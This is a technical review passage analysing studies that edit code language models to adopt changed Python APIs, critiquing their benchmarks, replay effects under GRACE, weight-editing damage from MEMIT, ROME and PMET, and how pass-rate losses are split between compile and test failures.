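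ReplaceAPI teaches the model nothing, so its 22.8% is how often the unedited model completes the line exactly when given the right name. Editing did not improve on that rate for new code. Among lines with the right name, AdaLoRA-L completed 29% exactly in Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 23% for ReplaceAPI, but in the other two models ReplaceAPI was ahead on this measure too. These results give little reason to think that the edits taught the models how to use the new functions, rather than just their names.

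Editing still has practical advantages over ReplaceAPI. ReplaceAPI has to wait for the complete output before it can check for old names, so a code editor can't display the suggestion word by word. Regenerating part of the line also takes time. With Qwen2.5-Coder, ReplaceAPI needed 3.31 seconds per prompt, against 1.56 for the edited model. However, ReplaceAPI works with models whose weights are not available, and it cannot damage the model.

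### The case that editing works

Among the text-based studies, Lin and colleagues' results are still the best evidence that a small edit can change which API a model uses, including in code it was not trained on. With AdaLoRA-L, all three models output the new API on at least 74% of different prompts, up from less than 3%, and specificity was at least 80%. The method also worked in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Results on different code varied between libraries, averaging 72.4% for SciPy and 87.1% for TensorFlow.

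These are real replacements, which Lin and colleagues consider a more realistic test than invented ones such as the `reverse` parameter that CodeUpdateArena adds to `numpy.argsort`. But the libraries had deprecated every old API in the Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma sets before those models' training data ended, so that data probably included many of the new calls. This makes real replacements easier in one respect, because an edit could succeed by making a familiar call more likely, without teaching the model a new interface.

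DeepSeek-Coder allows a small test of this, because libraries deprecated six of its 76 APIs after its training data ended. For these six, AdaLoRA-L did about as well on the edited and rewritten prompts, and slightly worse on different code. This is weak evidence because there were only 38 prompts. The model may also have seen even these new calls in training, since a replacement can exist for some time before a library deprecates the old function.

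### Which results rest on running code

The only scores in Lin and colleagues' study that come from running programs are those on HumanEval, which measure general programming ability.

| Model | Unedited, Pass@1 (%) | AdaLoRA, Pass@1 (%) | AdaLoRA-L, Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 46.9 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| CodeGemma | 31.1 | 23.7 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 29.9 | 26.2 | 29.3 |

The HumanEval scores support the claim that AdaLoRA-L does less damage than AdaLoRA, but HumanEval problems don't test the edited APIs. Lin and colleagues also consider HumanEval too indirect a measure of specificity, and their data support this. AdaLoRA lowered DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score by less than four points, while the share of unrelated prompts on which the model generated the same API as before fell from 86.4% to 55.0%.

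Lin and colleagues give two reasons for not running the edited calls. More than 3,000 prompts would each need their own tests, and the prompts often contain too little context for a model to work out the rest of the function. Both reasons are fair, but because the calls aren't run, no score in EDAPIBench shows how many of them would work.

Later work on deprecated APIs has questioned whether there should be a single reference. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that a piece of code often has several reasonable continuations, while an edit promotes only one. It proposes making the deprecated call less likely and leaving the model free to choose among the other continuations. This needs a different score, since a model that avoids the old call hasn't necessarily written a good one. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) sorts outputs by whether they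 contain the deprecated API, its replacement or neither, but it still does this by searching the text for names.

A test can check both which API the code calls and whether the code works. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) uses tasks for which both a current API and a deprecated one still run. It reports a lenient Pass@1 that accepts either API and a strict Pass@1 that accepts only the current one. One specially adapted model scored 80.5% on the lenient measure and 50.0% on the strict one when migrating old code, so about 38% of its working programs relied on a deprecated call.

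## The first test in a sandbox that removes the old API, November 2025

A program that calls a deprecated function can pass its tests only while the library still contains that function. In the first version of their study, from November 2025, Chhetri and colleagues invented 65 replacement functions, such as `math.square_root` for `math.sqrt`. They ran every generated program in a sandbox, a separate Python environment that had the new functions but not the old ones. A program that calls `math.sqrt` there stops with an error.

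### Problems, models and scores

The first version has 797 problems from HumanEval and from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a Google collection of 974 short exercises. Chhetri and colleagues used 259 for the edits (reliability). Another 328 were new problems that need the same functions (generalization), and 210 did not involve the changed functions (specificity).

They edited CodeLlama-7B, CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with constrained fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, PMET and GRACE. The three models were trained on different data with different cut-off dates, but an invented function appears in none of that data.

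Chhetri and colleagues graded each program on whether it compiled, passed some of the tests, or passed all of them. They also recorded whether it used the new function. If the task were to add up the odd factors of a number, possible answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Compiles | Passes some tests | Passes all tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `math.sqrt(n)` | no | no | no | Old API |
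| Tries every odd number up to n | yes | yes | yes | Workaround |
| Calls `math.square_root(n)` but counts some factors twice | yes | yes | no | Faulty adoption |
| Calls `math.square_root(n)` and counts correctly | yes | yes | yes | Adoption |

The third answer adds both members of each pair of factors without checking whether they are the same number. It correctly returns 78 for 45, but for 9 it counts the factor 3 twice and returns 16 instead of 13.

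The middle level mattered little, because only 1.5% to 7.0% of cases, depending on the model and the method, passed some tests but not all.

### Replaying a stored answer

GRACE worked much better on the problems used to edit CodeLlama than on new ones. With the largest of three GRACE settings, a budget of 270 edits, the model's solutions compiled for 93.4% of the problems used for editing and passed all tests for 65.2%, up from 40.5% before editing. On new problems that need the same functions, 47.2% of solutions compiled and 17.6% passed.

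The way GRACE stores an edit explains most of this gap. If the edit uses the odd-factor task, the stored value makes the model write the reference program, which contains `math.square_root(n)`. Repeating the same prompt matches the key exactly, so the model writes that program again. A prompt that asks for the distance between two points has a different hidden state. If that state lies outside the key's radius, the model still writes `math.sqrt`, and the program fails because the sandbox no longer contains that function.

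The memory has only an entry for one prompt, with a value that leads to one program. It has no entry recording that `math.sqrt` is now called `math.square_root`. An unedited model would also fail on the prompt about distances, so a low pass rate on new problems does not by itself show that the edit did damage.

A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem. If the prompt about distances fell within that radius, GRACE would insert the value that produces the odd-factor program. The answer might then contain `math.square_root`, but it would probably solve the wrong task.

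Few new prompts are likely to fall inside the radius. Li and colleagues had applied GRACE to CodeLlama at the same layer with the same starting radius of 1, and the model almost never produced the stored snippet even when an edited prompt was only reworded. There is no obvious reason to expect a different problem that needs the same function to be closer to the edited prompt.

Other researchers have found a similar gap outside code. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adding knowledge to compressed models, reports that GRACE recalled 91.1% of its stored answers word for word. The figure was 2.0% on prompts for which it had stored no key.

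### Why the pass rate rose on the edited problems

CodeLlama's pass rate on the edited problems rose by almost 25 points, though an edit that changes one function name should not make a model better at programming. Chhetri and colleagues attribute the rise to differences in the set of edited problems. The way they counted does seem to have changed. The pass rate before editing is a share of 259 problems, while the rates after editing appear to be shares of 287 combinations of a problem and an API.

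This can't explain the whole rise. Before editing, CodeLlama solved about 105 of the 259 problems. Even if it had solved all 28 additional combinations, it would have reached only 133 of 287, or 46%.

Replay is a better explanation. GRACE stores a complete, correct solution for each edit, so the model can pass by reproducing it, even if it could never have solved the problem itself. If so, whether the model had solved the problem before should make little difference. Consistent with this, 65.7% of the edited problems that CodeLlama had already solved still passed after editing, compared with 65.2% of edited problems overall.

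About a third of the problems CodeLlama used to solve therefore no longer passed. Replay is imperfect, since for 28% of the edited problems at least one program compiled but none passed. GRACE changes the hidden state at a single token, and the rest of the program has to follow from that change, where one wrong variable name is enough to fail the tests.

### Rewriting the weights

The locate-then-edit methods did much worse. With MEMIT, the share of problems for which the model wrote a program that compiled fell as low as 11.5%. A model that fails this often has lost much of its ability to write Python, even if it has learned the new function.

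MEMIT has to make a whole program probable by changing the hidden state at one token. *AnyEdit* offers a partial explanation of why this is hard. It reports that MEMIT edits to Llama 3 worked poorly when the model gave the target text a low probability before the edit, which is usually the case for long or unusually formatted text. A program that calls an invented function fits this description. MEMIT may then need a large change to the weights, which affects every prompt, unlike a GRACE entry. This would explain the damage, though the scores alone cannot confirm it.

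MEMIT, PMET and ROME produced 68% of the programs that failed to compile after editing. They were only three of the seven configurations Chhetri and colleagues tested, and GRACE with different settings made up another three. DeepSeek-Coder accounted for 48% of these failures, CodeLlama for 36% and CodeQwen for 15%.

The paper's text calls ROME, MEMIT and PMET "memory-based", although these three rewrite weights and GRACE is the method that adds a memory. It also gives CodeQwen a compile rate of 57.41%, which the tables list for DeepSeek-Coder. The conclusion describes a drop of more than 80 percentage points in reliability and generalization. On CodeLlama's edited problems, this could only refer to compile rates, because the pass rate starts at 40.5%.

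Damage to performance on unrelated problems is harder to judge. Chhetri and colleagues report that 30.8% of the generations on the specificity problems were regressions, or failures on tasks the model had previously solved. Constrained fine-tuning and the three GRACE settings each accounted for about 19% of these regressions. GRACE's share is surprising because it leaves the weights unchanged and acts only on prompts close to a stored one.

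Chance probably explains some of the regressions. The models sample their answers, so a model that solves a problem in 40% of its attempts will fail the next attempt 60% of the time, even without an edit. Running the unedited model twice would show how many regressions arise by chance.

### Adoption by method and model

The next table shows how often the new function appeared in the answers and whether it worked. Each cell lists adoption, faulty adoption and workarounds as percentages of all tasks at k = 5. The numbers after GRACE are its budgets.

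| Method | CodeLlama | CodeQwen | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.0 / 0.0 / 24.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 38.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 23.8 |
| GRACE-30 | 2.3 / 4.8 / 22.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 38.9 | 0.4 / 8.0 / 18.6 |
| GRACE-90 | 21.5 / 9.5 / 19.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 38.9 | 0.8 / 28.7 / 17.2 |
| GRACE-270 | 21.7 / 9.6 / 18.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 38.9 | 0.9 / 29.2 / 18.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 / 0.8 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 24.3 | 0.0 / 0.3 / 4.0 |
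| PMET | 0.0 / 0.8 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 31.3 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 3.8 |
| ROME | 0.0 / 1.4 / 5.8 | 0.1 / 0.4 / 19.3 | 0.0 / 1.2 / 4.9 |

Nearly all the adoption comes from GRACE on CodeLlama. Chhetri and colleagues' description of GRACE as the only method that consistently supports adoption holds for one of the three models in their table.

With GRACE, DeepSeek-Coder's answers included the new function about as often as CodeLlama's, but its programs hardly ever worked. Counting only appearances of the new name would have rated the two models about equally, even though CodeLlama's rate of passing programs that used the new function was 24 times as high. The scores do not show why DeepSeek-Coder's programs failed so much more often.

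CodeQwen passed the most tests but almost never used a new function. Its results under GRACE are identical for all three budgets and differ from those under constrained fine-tuning by only 0.1 points. The two methods probably did not change what the model wrote. This is odd because in Li and colleagues' tests, GRACE made the same model reproduce 90.3% of the edited snippets exactly. The cause may be how the sandbox study applied GRACE to CodeQwen rather than a property of the model.

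The results for constrained fine-tuning raise a similar doubt. After a single edit, none of the three models ever wrote the new function, yet Li and colleagues had used this method to make CodeQwen reproduce 68.4% of edited snippets. They say that the method was designed for one-token answers and that they adapted it to train on longer ones, so a difference in implementation could explain the failures.

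The revised version of the study describes the GRACE budgets as 30, 90 and 270 edits, which is also puzzling, because a limit on edits should have no effect when the model contains only one. Yet adoption on CodeLlama jumped from 2.3% to 21.5% between the budgets of 30 and 90, then levelled off. A limit on the number of training steps for the stored value would be more likely to produce this pattern. With too few steps, the value would not yet lead to the right program, and beyond a certain point further steps would add nothing.

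### Signs of replay in the adoption figures

The adoption percentages cover all three sets of problems together, which appear to contain 993 problem-API pairs: 287 edited, 432 new and 274 unrelated. The edited pairs are 28.9% of the total.

If GRACE only replayed stored programs, the new function would appear in about that share of the answers. At k = 1, the function appeared in 29.7% of CodeLlama's answers and 25.9% of DeepSeek-Coder's, counting both adoption and faulty adoption.

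The edits probably transferred to some new problems. CodeLlama's adoption rate at k = 1 was 21.0%, or about 208 tasks, but only about 187 of the edited problems passed. At least 20 or so adoptions must have come from other problems, presumably new ones that needed the same function. That is about 5% of the new problems.

Extra attempts raised the workaround rate more than the adoption rate. When CodeLlama had five attempts instead of one, GRACE-270's adoption rate rose only from 21.0% to 21.7%, while its workaround rate rose from 15.3% to 18.9%. Under constrained fine-tuning, the workaround rate rose from 17.8% to 24.5%. The model produces much the same output each time it repeats a stored program, but when it has to work out an answer, it may succeed on the third or fourth attempt.

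### The 11% and the 88%

In the first version, about 11% of all programs that passed every test after a single edit adopted the new API, and about 88% were workarounds. These percentages combine very different cases.

The 11% pools all models and methods, which hides a large difference between GRACE on CodeLlama and the other combinations. It also appears to count GRACE three times, once for each budget. Calculated this way, the table above gives about 10%. Counting only GRACE-270 lowers the figure to 8%. Adoptions make up 53% of the successes for GRACE-270 on CodeLlama, but only 0.4% for all the other combinations together.

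The 88% is too high as a measure of how often models avoided a function they were supposed to use, because the count of workarounds includes specificity problems, where the model had no reason to call the new function. For example, a correct program that sorts a list of names without calling `math.square_root` would count as a workaround.

The published figures for GRACE-270 on CodeLlama give a rough estimate of how much this matters. At k = 1, adoption and workarounds together come to 36.3%, or about 360 tasks. At most 263 of these can be edited or new problems, because 187 edited problems and 76 new ones passed. The remaining 97 or more must be specificity problems, which make up nearly two thirds of the 152 tasks counted as workarounds.

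This can't explain all of CodeQwen's workarounds. The specificity problems are 27.6% of the tasks, and CodeQwen passed 38.9% of them all under GRACE without using a new function. So on at least 11% of all tasks, more than 100, it passed a problem chosen for the changed function without calling the replacement. For example, it might have written `n ** 0.5` instead of `math.square_root(n)`.

Even with these corrections, the edited models other than CodeLlama with GRACE regularly solved problems but almost never used the new function to do so. Their pass rates are therefore a very poor measure of whether the edits worked.

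### How the compile errors changed

Chhetri and colleagues also compared compile errors before and after editing the models. The table shows each type of error as a share of all compile errors.

| Error | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SyntaxError` | 28.9 | 52.5 | +23.6 |
| `IndentationError` | 44.5 | 25.0 | −19.5 |
| `NameError` | 19.7 | 16.5 | −3.2 |
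| `TypeError` | 4.6 | 3.6 | −1.0 |
| `AttributeError` | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Others | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Several of these, including `NameError` and `TypeError`, normally arise only when a program runs, so the study's compile rates cover more than parsing.

After editing, the combined share of syntax and indentation errors rose only from 73.4% to 77.5%. Python treats an `IndentationError`, raised when the spaces at the start of a line do not fit the structure of the code, as a kind of syntax error. The share of other syntax errors, such as unclosed brackets or broken expressions, nearly doubled, mainly because they replaced indentation errors.

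These are also shares, not counts. If failures tripled from 100 to 300, indentation errors would rise from about 45 to 75 even though their share fell from 44.5% to 25%. MEMIT, ROME and PMET cause most of the failures, so the shares after editing mainly reflect the kinds of broken code those three methods produce. They aren't a good guide to what goes wrong under GRACE or constrained fine-tuning.

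A few types of error appeared only after editing, including `ModuleNotFoundError`, which Python raises when a program imports a module that doesn't exist. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that edits sometimes disturb import statements. The new types were rare, each making up at most 0.2% of the errors.

The low figure for `AttributeError` is harder to explain. Calling a removed function such as `math.sqrt` normally raises this error, so if edited models kept writing the old calls, it should have become one of the most common errors.

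One possible reason is that Chhetri and colleagues put programs without the new API in a separate category, non-adoption, and may have left them out of the error counts. They call non-adoption the most common failure at this stage, and CodeQwen accounts for 54% of it. Some of the removed functions may also have been built-ins such as `sum`, which a program calls without naming a module, so calling one after its removal raises a `NameError`. In either case, the error table understates how often a model failed because it kept using the old function.

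## Why edited models fail to compile or fail the tests after one API change

After a single edit, a model may fail because it still writes the old call or because the edit has damaged its ability to write Python. The first version of the sandbox study, which Chhetri and colleagues submitted on 5 November 2025, could not easily separate these two causes. In 2026, probably in May, they revised it with a larger benchmark and calculated how much of the loss came from compile failures and how much from test failures.

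### The revised benchmark

The revised benchmark has 1,875 problems. Of these, 1,658 come from APPS, a large collection of problems from programming websites, and the rest come from HumanEval and MBPP. Chhetri and colleagues searched the reference solutions in all three datasets for API calls and found 21,430 pairs of a problem and an API. They sampled 2,040 of these pairs, covering 140 APIs.

The first version only replaced functions with renamed equivalents, while the revised version includes all five kinds of change. For example, `tuple(x)` becomes `create_tuple(x)`, `isinstance(x, int)` becomes `isinstance(int, x)`, and `max` returns the largest value and its position. Chhetri and colleagues also added A-GRACE and MALMEN, for a total of seven methods, and kept the same three models.

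The current version uses the reliability problems only to make the edits, and reports scores for generalization and specificity. This removes the effect that dominated the first version, in which GRACE scored well on CodeLlama by replaying stored programs.

### A compile check that includes signatures

The sandbox replaces the original function with the changed one and runs every program in a fresh Python interpreter. Before running the tests, it checks the program's syntax with Python's `compile()` and compares the program's calls with the changed interface. A program that fails either check counts as a compile failure.

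In one of the paper's examples, `bin`, the Python function that writes a number in binary, becomes `bin(n, prefix_required=True)`, and the new argument is compulsory. Code that calls `bin(n)` is syntactically valid but fails the compile check because it omits that argument. MEMIT, ROME and PMET also fail the check on this example, but because they produce code that is not valid Python.

The following lines, written for illustration, could each end a function that counts the ones in a number's binary form.

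```python
    return bin(n).count("1")                          # old call
    return bin(n, prefix_required=True).count("1")    # new call
    return bin(n, n, (n).count(                       # broken syntax
```

| Answer | Grammar | Signature | Compile check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old call | valid | argument missing | fail |
| New call | valid | fits | pass |
| Broken syntax | invalid | not reached | fail |

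The first and third answers get the same score, but the first comes from a model that can still program and has not learned the change. A programmer could fix that answer by adding one argument.

Not every old call fails at this stage. A check of names and arguments would treat the five kinds of change differently.

| Change | Old call | Compile check | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | `tuple(x)` | fail: no such function | not reached |
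| New optional parameter | `all(x)` | pass | pass |
| New required parameter | `heappush(heap, item)` | fail: argument missing | not reached |
| Reordered parameters | `isinstance(x, int)` | pass: two arguments, as required | fail |
| Changed return type | `max(nums)` | pass | fail if the program needs a number |

A model that ignores every API change will produce both compile failures and test failures, in proportions that depend on how often each kind of change occurs in the benchmark.

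Chhetri and colleagues also sort failures into stages: compilation, API adaptation, execution and behaviour. They count use of the old API as an API adaptation failure. But the compile check can reject an old call first, so some compilation failures are probably also caused by using the old API.

### Scores after one edit

The next two tables give Compiles@5 followed by Pass@5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compiles@5 is the share of problems where at least one of five programs passed the compile check. The first table covers generalization.

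| Method | CodeLlama | CodeQwen | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.66 |
| GRACE | 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.66 |
| A-GRACE | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
| MALMEN | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.57 |
| MEMIT | 0.50 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.23 |
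| PMET | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.66 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.26 |

The second covers specificity.

| Method | CodeLlama | CodeQwen | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.83 |
| A-GRACE | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.82 |
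| MALMEN | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.67 | 0.89 / 0.61 |
| MEMIT | 0.66 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| PMET | 0.79 / 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.60 / 0.37 |
| ROME | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.36 |

Constrained fine-tuning, GRACE and A-GRACE work in quite different ways, yet their generalization scores for any one model lie within three points of each other. Three such different methods would be unlikely to improve a model's generalization by the same amount. A simpler explanation is that all three left most answers to new problems unchanged.

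ROME, MEMIT and PMET seriously damaged CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. After MEMIT edits, DeepSeek-Coder produced no code that compiled for about half of the specificity problems, although no API in them had changed. The same methods affected CodeQwen much less, and PMET's specificity scores on that model nearly match GRACE's. In the first version, Chhetri and colleagues followed earlier work and edited layer 5 with ROME and layers 4 to 8 with MEMIT and PMET in every model. The best layers may well differ between models, so these results do not show how well each method could perform with settings chosen for each model.

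### Splitting the loss between compiling and passing

Since a program must compile before it can pass, Chhetri and colleagues write the pass rate as a product:

P = C × Q

The pass rate P is the product of two factors, C and Q. C is Compiles@k, and Q is the share of problems the model solves among those for which it writes a compiling program. For GRACE on CodeLlama's generalization problems, C is 0.74 and P is 0.64, so Q is 0.64/0.74, or about 0.865. Both factors were 1.00 before the edit, so the pass rate has fallen by 0.36. The task is to divide this loss between C and Q.

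How much of the drop in pass rate each factor accounts for depends on which one falls first. If C falls first, while Q is still 1.00, the pass rate drops from 1.00 to 0.74. Compilation then accounts for a loss of 0.26, and the later fall in Q for the remaining 0.10. If Q falls first, the pass rate drops to 0.865, so Q accounts for a loss of 0.135 and C for the remaining 0.225.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, take the average over all possible orders. With two factors there are only two orders. If the subscript 0 stands for the unedited model and 1 for the edited one, the averages are

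φ_C = (C₁ − C₀)(Q₀ + Q₁) / 2

φ_Q = (Q₁ − Q₀)(C₀ + C₁) / 2

The two parts always add up to the whole change in P. For CodeLlama they come out as follows.

| | GRACE | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles@5 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Pass@5 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Q | 0.865 | 0.52 |
| Loss from compiling (φ_C) | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| Loss after compiling (φ_Q) | −0.12 | −0.36 |
| Total loss | −0.36 | −0.74 |
| Share due to compiling | 67% | 51% |

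Averaged over the three models, the compile share on generalization ranges from 43% for MALMEN to 60% for constrained fine-tuning and GRACE. On specificity it is lower, from 6% for constrained fine-tuning to 40% for MEMIT. Chhetri and colleagues conclude that failures on generalization come mainly from code that does not compile, and failures on specificity mainly from code that compiles and then goes wrong. (After many successive edits, compile failures account for most of the loss.)

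They describe compilation as the dominant source of failure on generalization for every method, but its average share for MALMEN is only 43%. The shares also vary by model. Applying the formula to the rounded scores gives a compile share of about 40% for ROME and 42% for PMET on CodeLlama. GRACE's share is about 70% on CodeQwen but only 45% on DeepSeek-Coder.

With five samples per problem, the split can also understate compile failures. If four of the five programs do not compile and the fifth compiles but fails a test, Compiles@5 is 1 and Pass@5 is 0 for that problem. The whole loss then counts as a failure after compilation, even though one of the other four programs might have passed if it had compiled.

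### An edit that did nothing and an edit that did damage

GRACE has a higher compile share than MEMIT on CodeLlama, though it did far less harm. These results are compatible because an edit that changes nothing can also produce a high compile share.

If a model solved 100 problems with the original library and an edit left its answers unchanged, some of them would fail in a sandbox containing the changed functions. In this example, 26 answers would fail to compile because the old call uses a name that no longer exists or lacks a required argument. Another 10 would compile but fail the tests because the arguments are in the wrong order or the result has an unexpected type. The other 64 would pass because they contain a call that still works or never used the function. This model would score 0.74 on compiling and 0.64 on passing, the same as GRACE on CodeLlama. The Shapley split would attribute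 two thirds of the loss to compilation, even though the model writes Python as well as before.

The numbers in this example are invented, and GRACE probably had some effect, since a few of CodeLlama's passing programs use the changed API correctly. But the example shows that we can't tell from the share of programs that compile whether the model has changed or only the library has.

The specificity problems can separate the two causes because they don't need the changed API, so an old call can't explain a compile failure on them. With GRACE, CodeLlama's compile rate on specificity stayed at 1.00, so nearly all the compile failures on generalization probably come from old calls. With MEMIT, the rate fell to 0.66, so the edit itself must have caused many of the failures.

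A rough calculation suggests that the effects of the two causes multiply. If GRACE's 0.74 on generalization is what an undamaged CodeLlama scores when it keeps using old calls, and if an edit damages both sets of problems equally, then a method's predicted compile rate on generalization is 0.74 times its compile rate on specificity.

| Method, on CodeLlama | Compiles@5 on specificity | Predicted on generalization | Actual |
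|---|---|---|---|
| MALMEN | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| MEMIT | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| PMET | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The same calculation for CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder is never off by much more than 0.05. If any of these four methods had taught a model to write the new calls, its actual score should be well above the prediction. MALMEN is slightly above it in all three models, by 0.05 in DeepSeek-Coder, but the assumptions are too rough for differences of that size to mean much. The compile rates are consistent with old calls lowering every method's score by about the same amount, and with the methods differing in how much further damage they do.

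### Was the unedited model ever tested with the changed API?

The unedited models score 1.00 on everything. They must have been run with the original library, because in the changed sandbox a model that hadn't learned `create_tuple` would keep calling `tuple` and fail. Chhetri and colleagues compare these scores with those of edited models run with the changed library, so both the model and the library differ between the rows. They give no score for an unedited model in the changed sandbox, which is needed to show what the edits achieved.

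In the first version, GRACE probably did not change CodeQwen's answers at all, because the results were identical at every budget. If so, those results show approximately what an unedited CodeQwen does when the old functions disappear.

| CodeQwen, first version | Compiles@5 (%) | Pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization, before editing | 99.1 | 73.5 |
| Generalization, after GRACE | 46.1 | 27.8 |
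| Specificity, before editing | 99.0 | 61.9 |
| Specificity, after GRACE | 98.9 | 61.7 |

The pass rate fell by 45.7 points on problems that needed a replaced function and hardly changed on the others. An unchanged model working with a changed library would produce this pattern, whereas a damaged model would have done worse on both kinds of problem.

In the abstract of their first version, Chhetri and colleagues report that correctness fell by 45 points "even in the best-performing setting", and they present this as evidence that single edits consistently degrade models. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 45 points as GRACE's largest drop on generalization, which occurred with CodeQwen. That drop probably comes from the model still using functions that no longer exist. The edit was supposed to prevent this and failed, but the drop isn't evidence that editing made the model worse.

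For the revised version, the fall from 1.00 to between 0.62 and 0.69 under GRACE, A-GRACE and constrained fine-tuning therefore does not measure harm. An unedited model might score about the same, or somewhat lower if the edits helped a little. For MEMIT on DeepSeek-Coder, however, the specificity scores clearly show damage.

### What happens when a benchmark keeps only solved problems

A baseline Pass@5 of 1.00 also means that the scores cover only problems the unedited model solved at least once in five attempts. All three models have this score, so presumably either each has its own set of problems or the benchmark includes only problems that all three solved. This selection makes a decline after editing almost certain, even on specificity and even if the edit does nothing.

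Some problems enter the benchmark through luck, so a model can appear to lose them even when it hasn't changed. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it succeeds, the problem enters the benchmark. When the same model makes another five attempts, its chance of at least one success is still about 67%, so about a third of such problems will look like losses.

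In an invented set of 100 problems, with numbers chosen to resemble CodeLlama's, the model succeeds on average in 85% of its attempts at 75 problems and 20% of its attempts at the other 25. Those 25 were selected because each had at least one success in the first run, which raises their pass rate in that run to about 30%.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented set, first run | 0.71 | 1.00 |
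| Invented set, second run of the same model | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| CodeLlama on specificity, unedited | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CodeLlama on specificity, after GRACE | 0.70 | 0.92 |

CodeLlama's Pass@5 fell eight points after the edit, while its Pass@1 barely changed. An edit that made the model worse at programming should have lowered both. The pattern is much closer to what a second run of an unchanged model would give. However, many other mixtures of easy and hard problems would also fit, and only a second run could confirm this explanation.

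In the first version of the benchmark, which included problems the unedited model could not solve, DeepSeek-Coder solved 63 of the 210 specificity problems before editing. After GRACE with the largest budget, it still solved 53 of those 63, a loss of 16%. Its overall pass rate on specificity nevertheless rose from 30.0% to 33.9%, because it now solved problems it had missed before. (The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the second is a share of 274 combinations of a problem and an API.) The revised benchmark excludes problems the unedited model failed, so the edited model cannot gain any. DeepSeek-Coder's Pass@5 after GRACE is 0.83 on this benchmark, almost the same as the share it kept in the first version (0.84).

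Selection would also explain why DeepSeek-Coder lost more than the other models under GRACE. Its answers vary more between attempts, so more of the problems it solved were solved by chance. On the first version's specificity problems, the unedited model had a Pass@1 of 19.2% and a Pass@5 of 30.0%, a much larger relative gap than CodeQwen's 54.5% and 61.9%.

Random variation between runs could help explain the low compile shares on specificity. If an unchanged model were run a second time, its code would nearly always compile, and its occasional failures would be wrong answers. With GRACE on CodeLlama, Compiles@5 stayed at 1.00, so the Shapley split assigns the whole loss of 0.08 to failures after compilation. Chhetri and colleagues interpret such losses as runtime or behavioural errors on unrelated tasks, but for the three gentlest methods, most of the losses may be due to chance.

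Selection also affects generalization, so part of the loss in generalization would have occurred even without an edit or a new API. Selection cannot explain MEMIT's specificity score of 0.37 on CodeLlama, because GRACE scored 0.92 under the same selection.

### Unedited models on changed interfaces

*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three code models with 1 to 9 billion parameters before and after editing, a comparison missing from the sandbox study. The models were tested on tasks that need a changed interface. PyEvo has 622 tasks based on changes to Python's standard library, and RustEvo has 708 for Rust. Each model was scored on all the tasks, whether or not it had solved them before, and always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't affect the results.

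The unedited models passed 20.1% of the tasks on average. On RustEvo, the compiler rejected 44.8% of their programs, and 24.8% avoided the required interface. On PyEvo, 72.0% of their programs failed the tests. Rust's compiler checks names, arguments and types before a program runs, so an outdated call tends to count as a compile failure in Rust and as a test failure in Python. The signature check in Chhetri and colleagues' sandbox means that some Python errors count as compile failures too.

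Gu and colleagues found that single edits raised the average pass rate from a baseline of 20.1% to 48.4% with STAR, an earlier method that changes selected neurons, and to 66.7% with ASTRA, their own method.

ASTRA first uses teacher forcing to find where the model would depart from the reference solution. In one of the paper's examples, Python's `wait_for` has lost its `loop` parameter. Where the new call should end with a closing bracket, the model assigns a higher probability to a comma, because it would go on to pass `loop`. The edit must make the bracket more probable than the comma by a set margin.

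A program usually has many such places, and correcting one can disturb another. Suppose two tokens each need their lead over the rival token to rise by 3 points, and every point of correction for one lowers the other's lead by half a point. Correcting each by 3 separately raises both leads by only 1.5. Solving for both together gives a correction of 6 each, which raises each lead by the required 6 − 3 = 3 points. ASTRA solves one system of linear equations for all the tokens that need correction, applies the change to a small share of the neurons, and checks the model again, repeating this for up to ten rounds.

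Across the models and languages, this involved an average of 85 to 293 tokens per task. The count covers four wordings of each task and includes tokens that the model already predicted correctly but by too small a margin. Even so, it helps explain why ROME, MEMIT and PMET, which make each edit at a single token, perform poorly on code.

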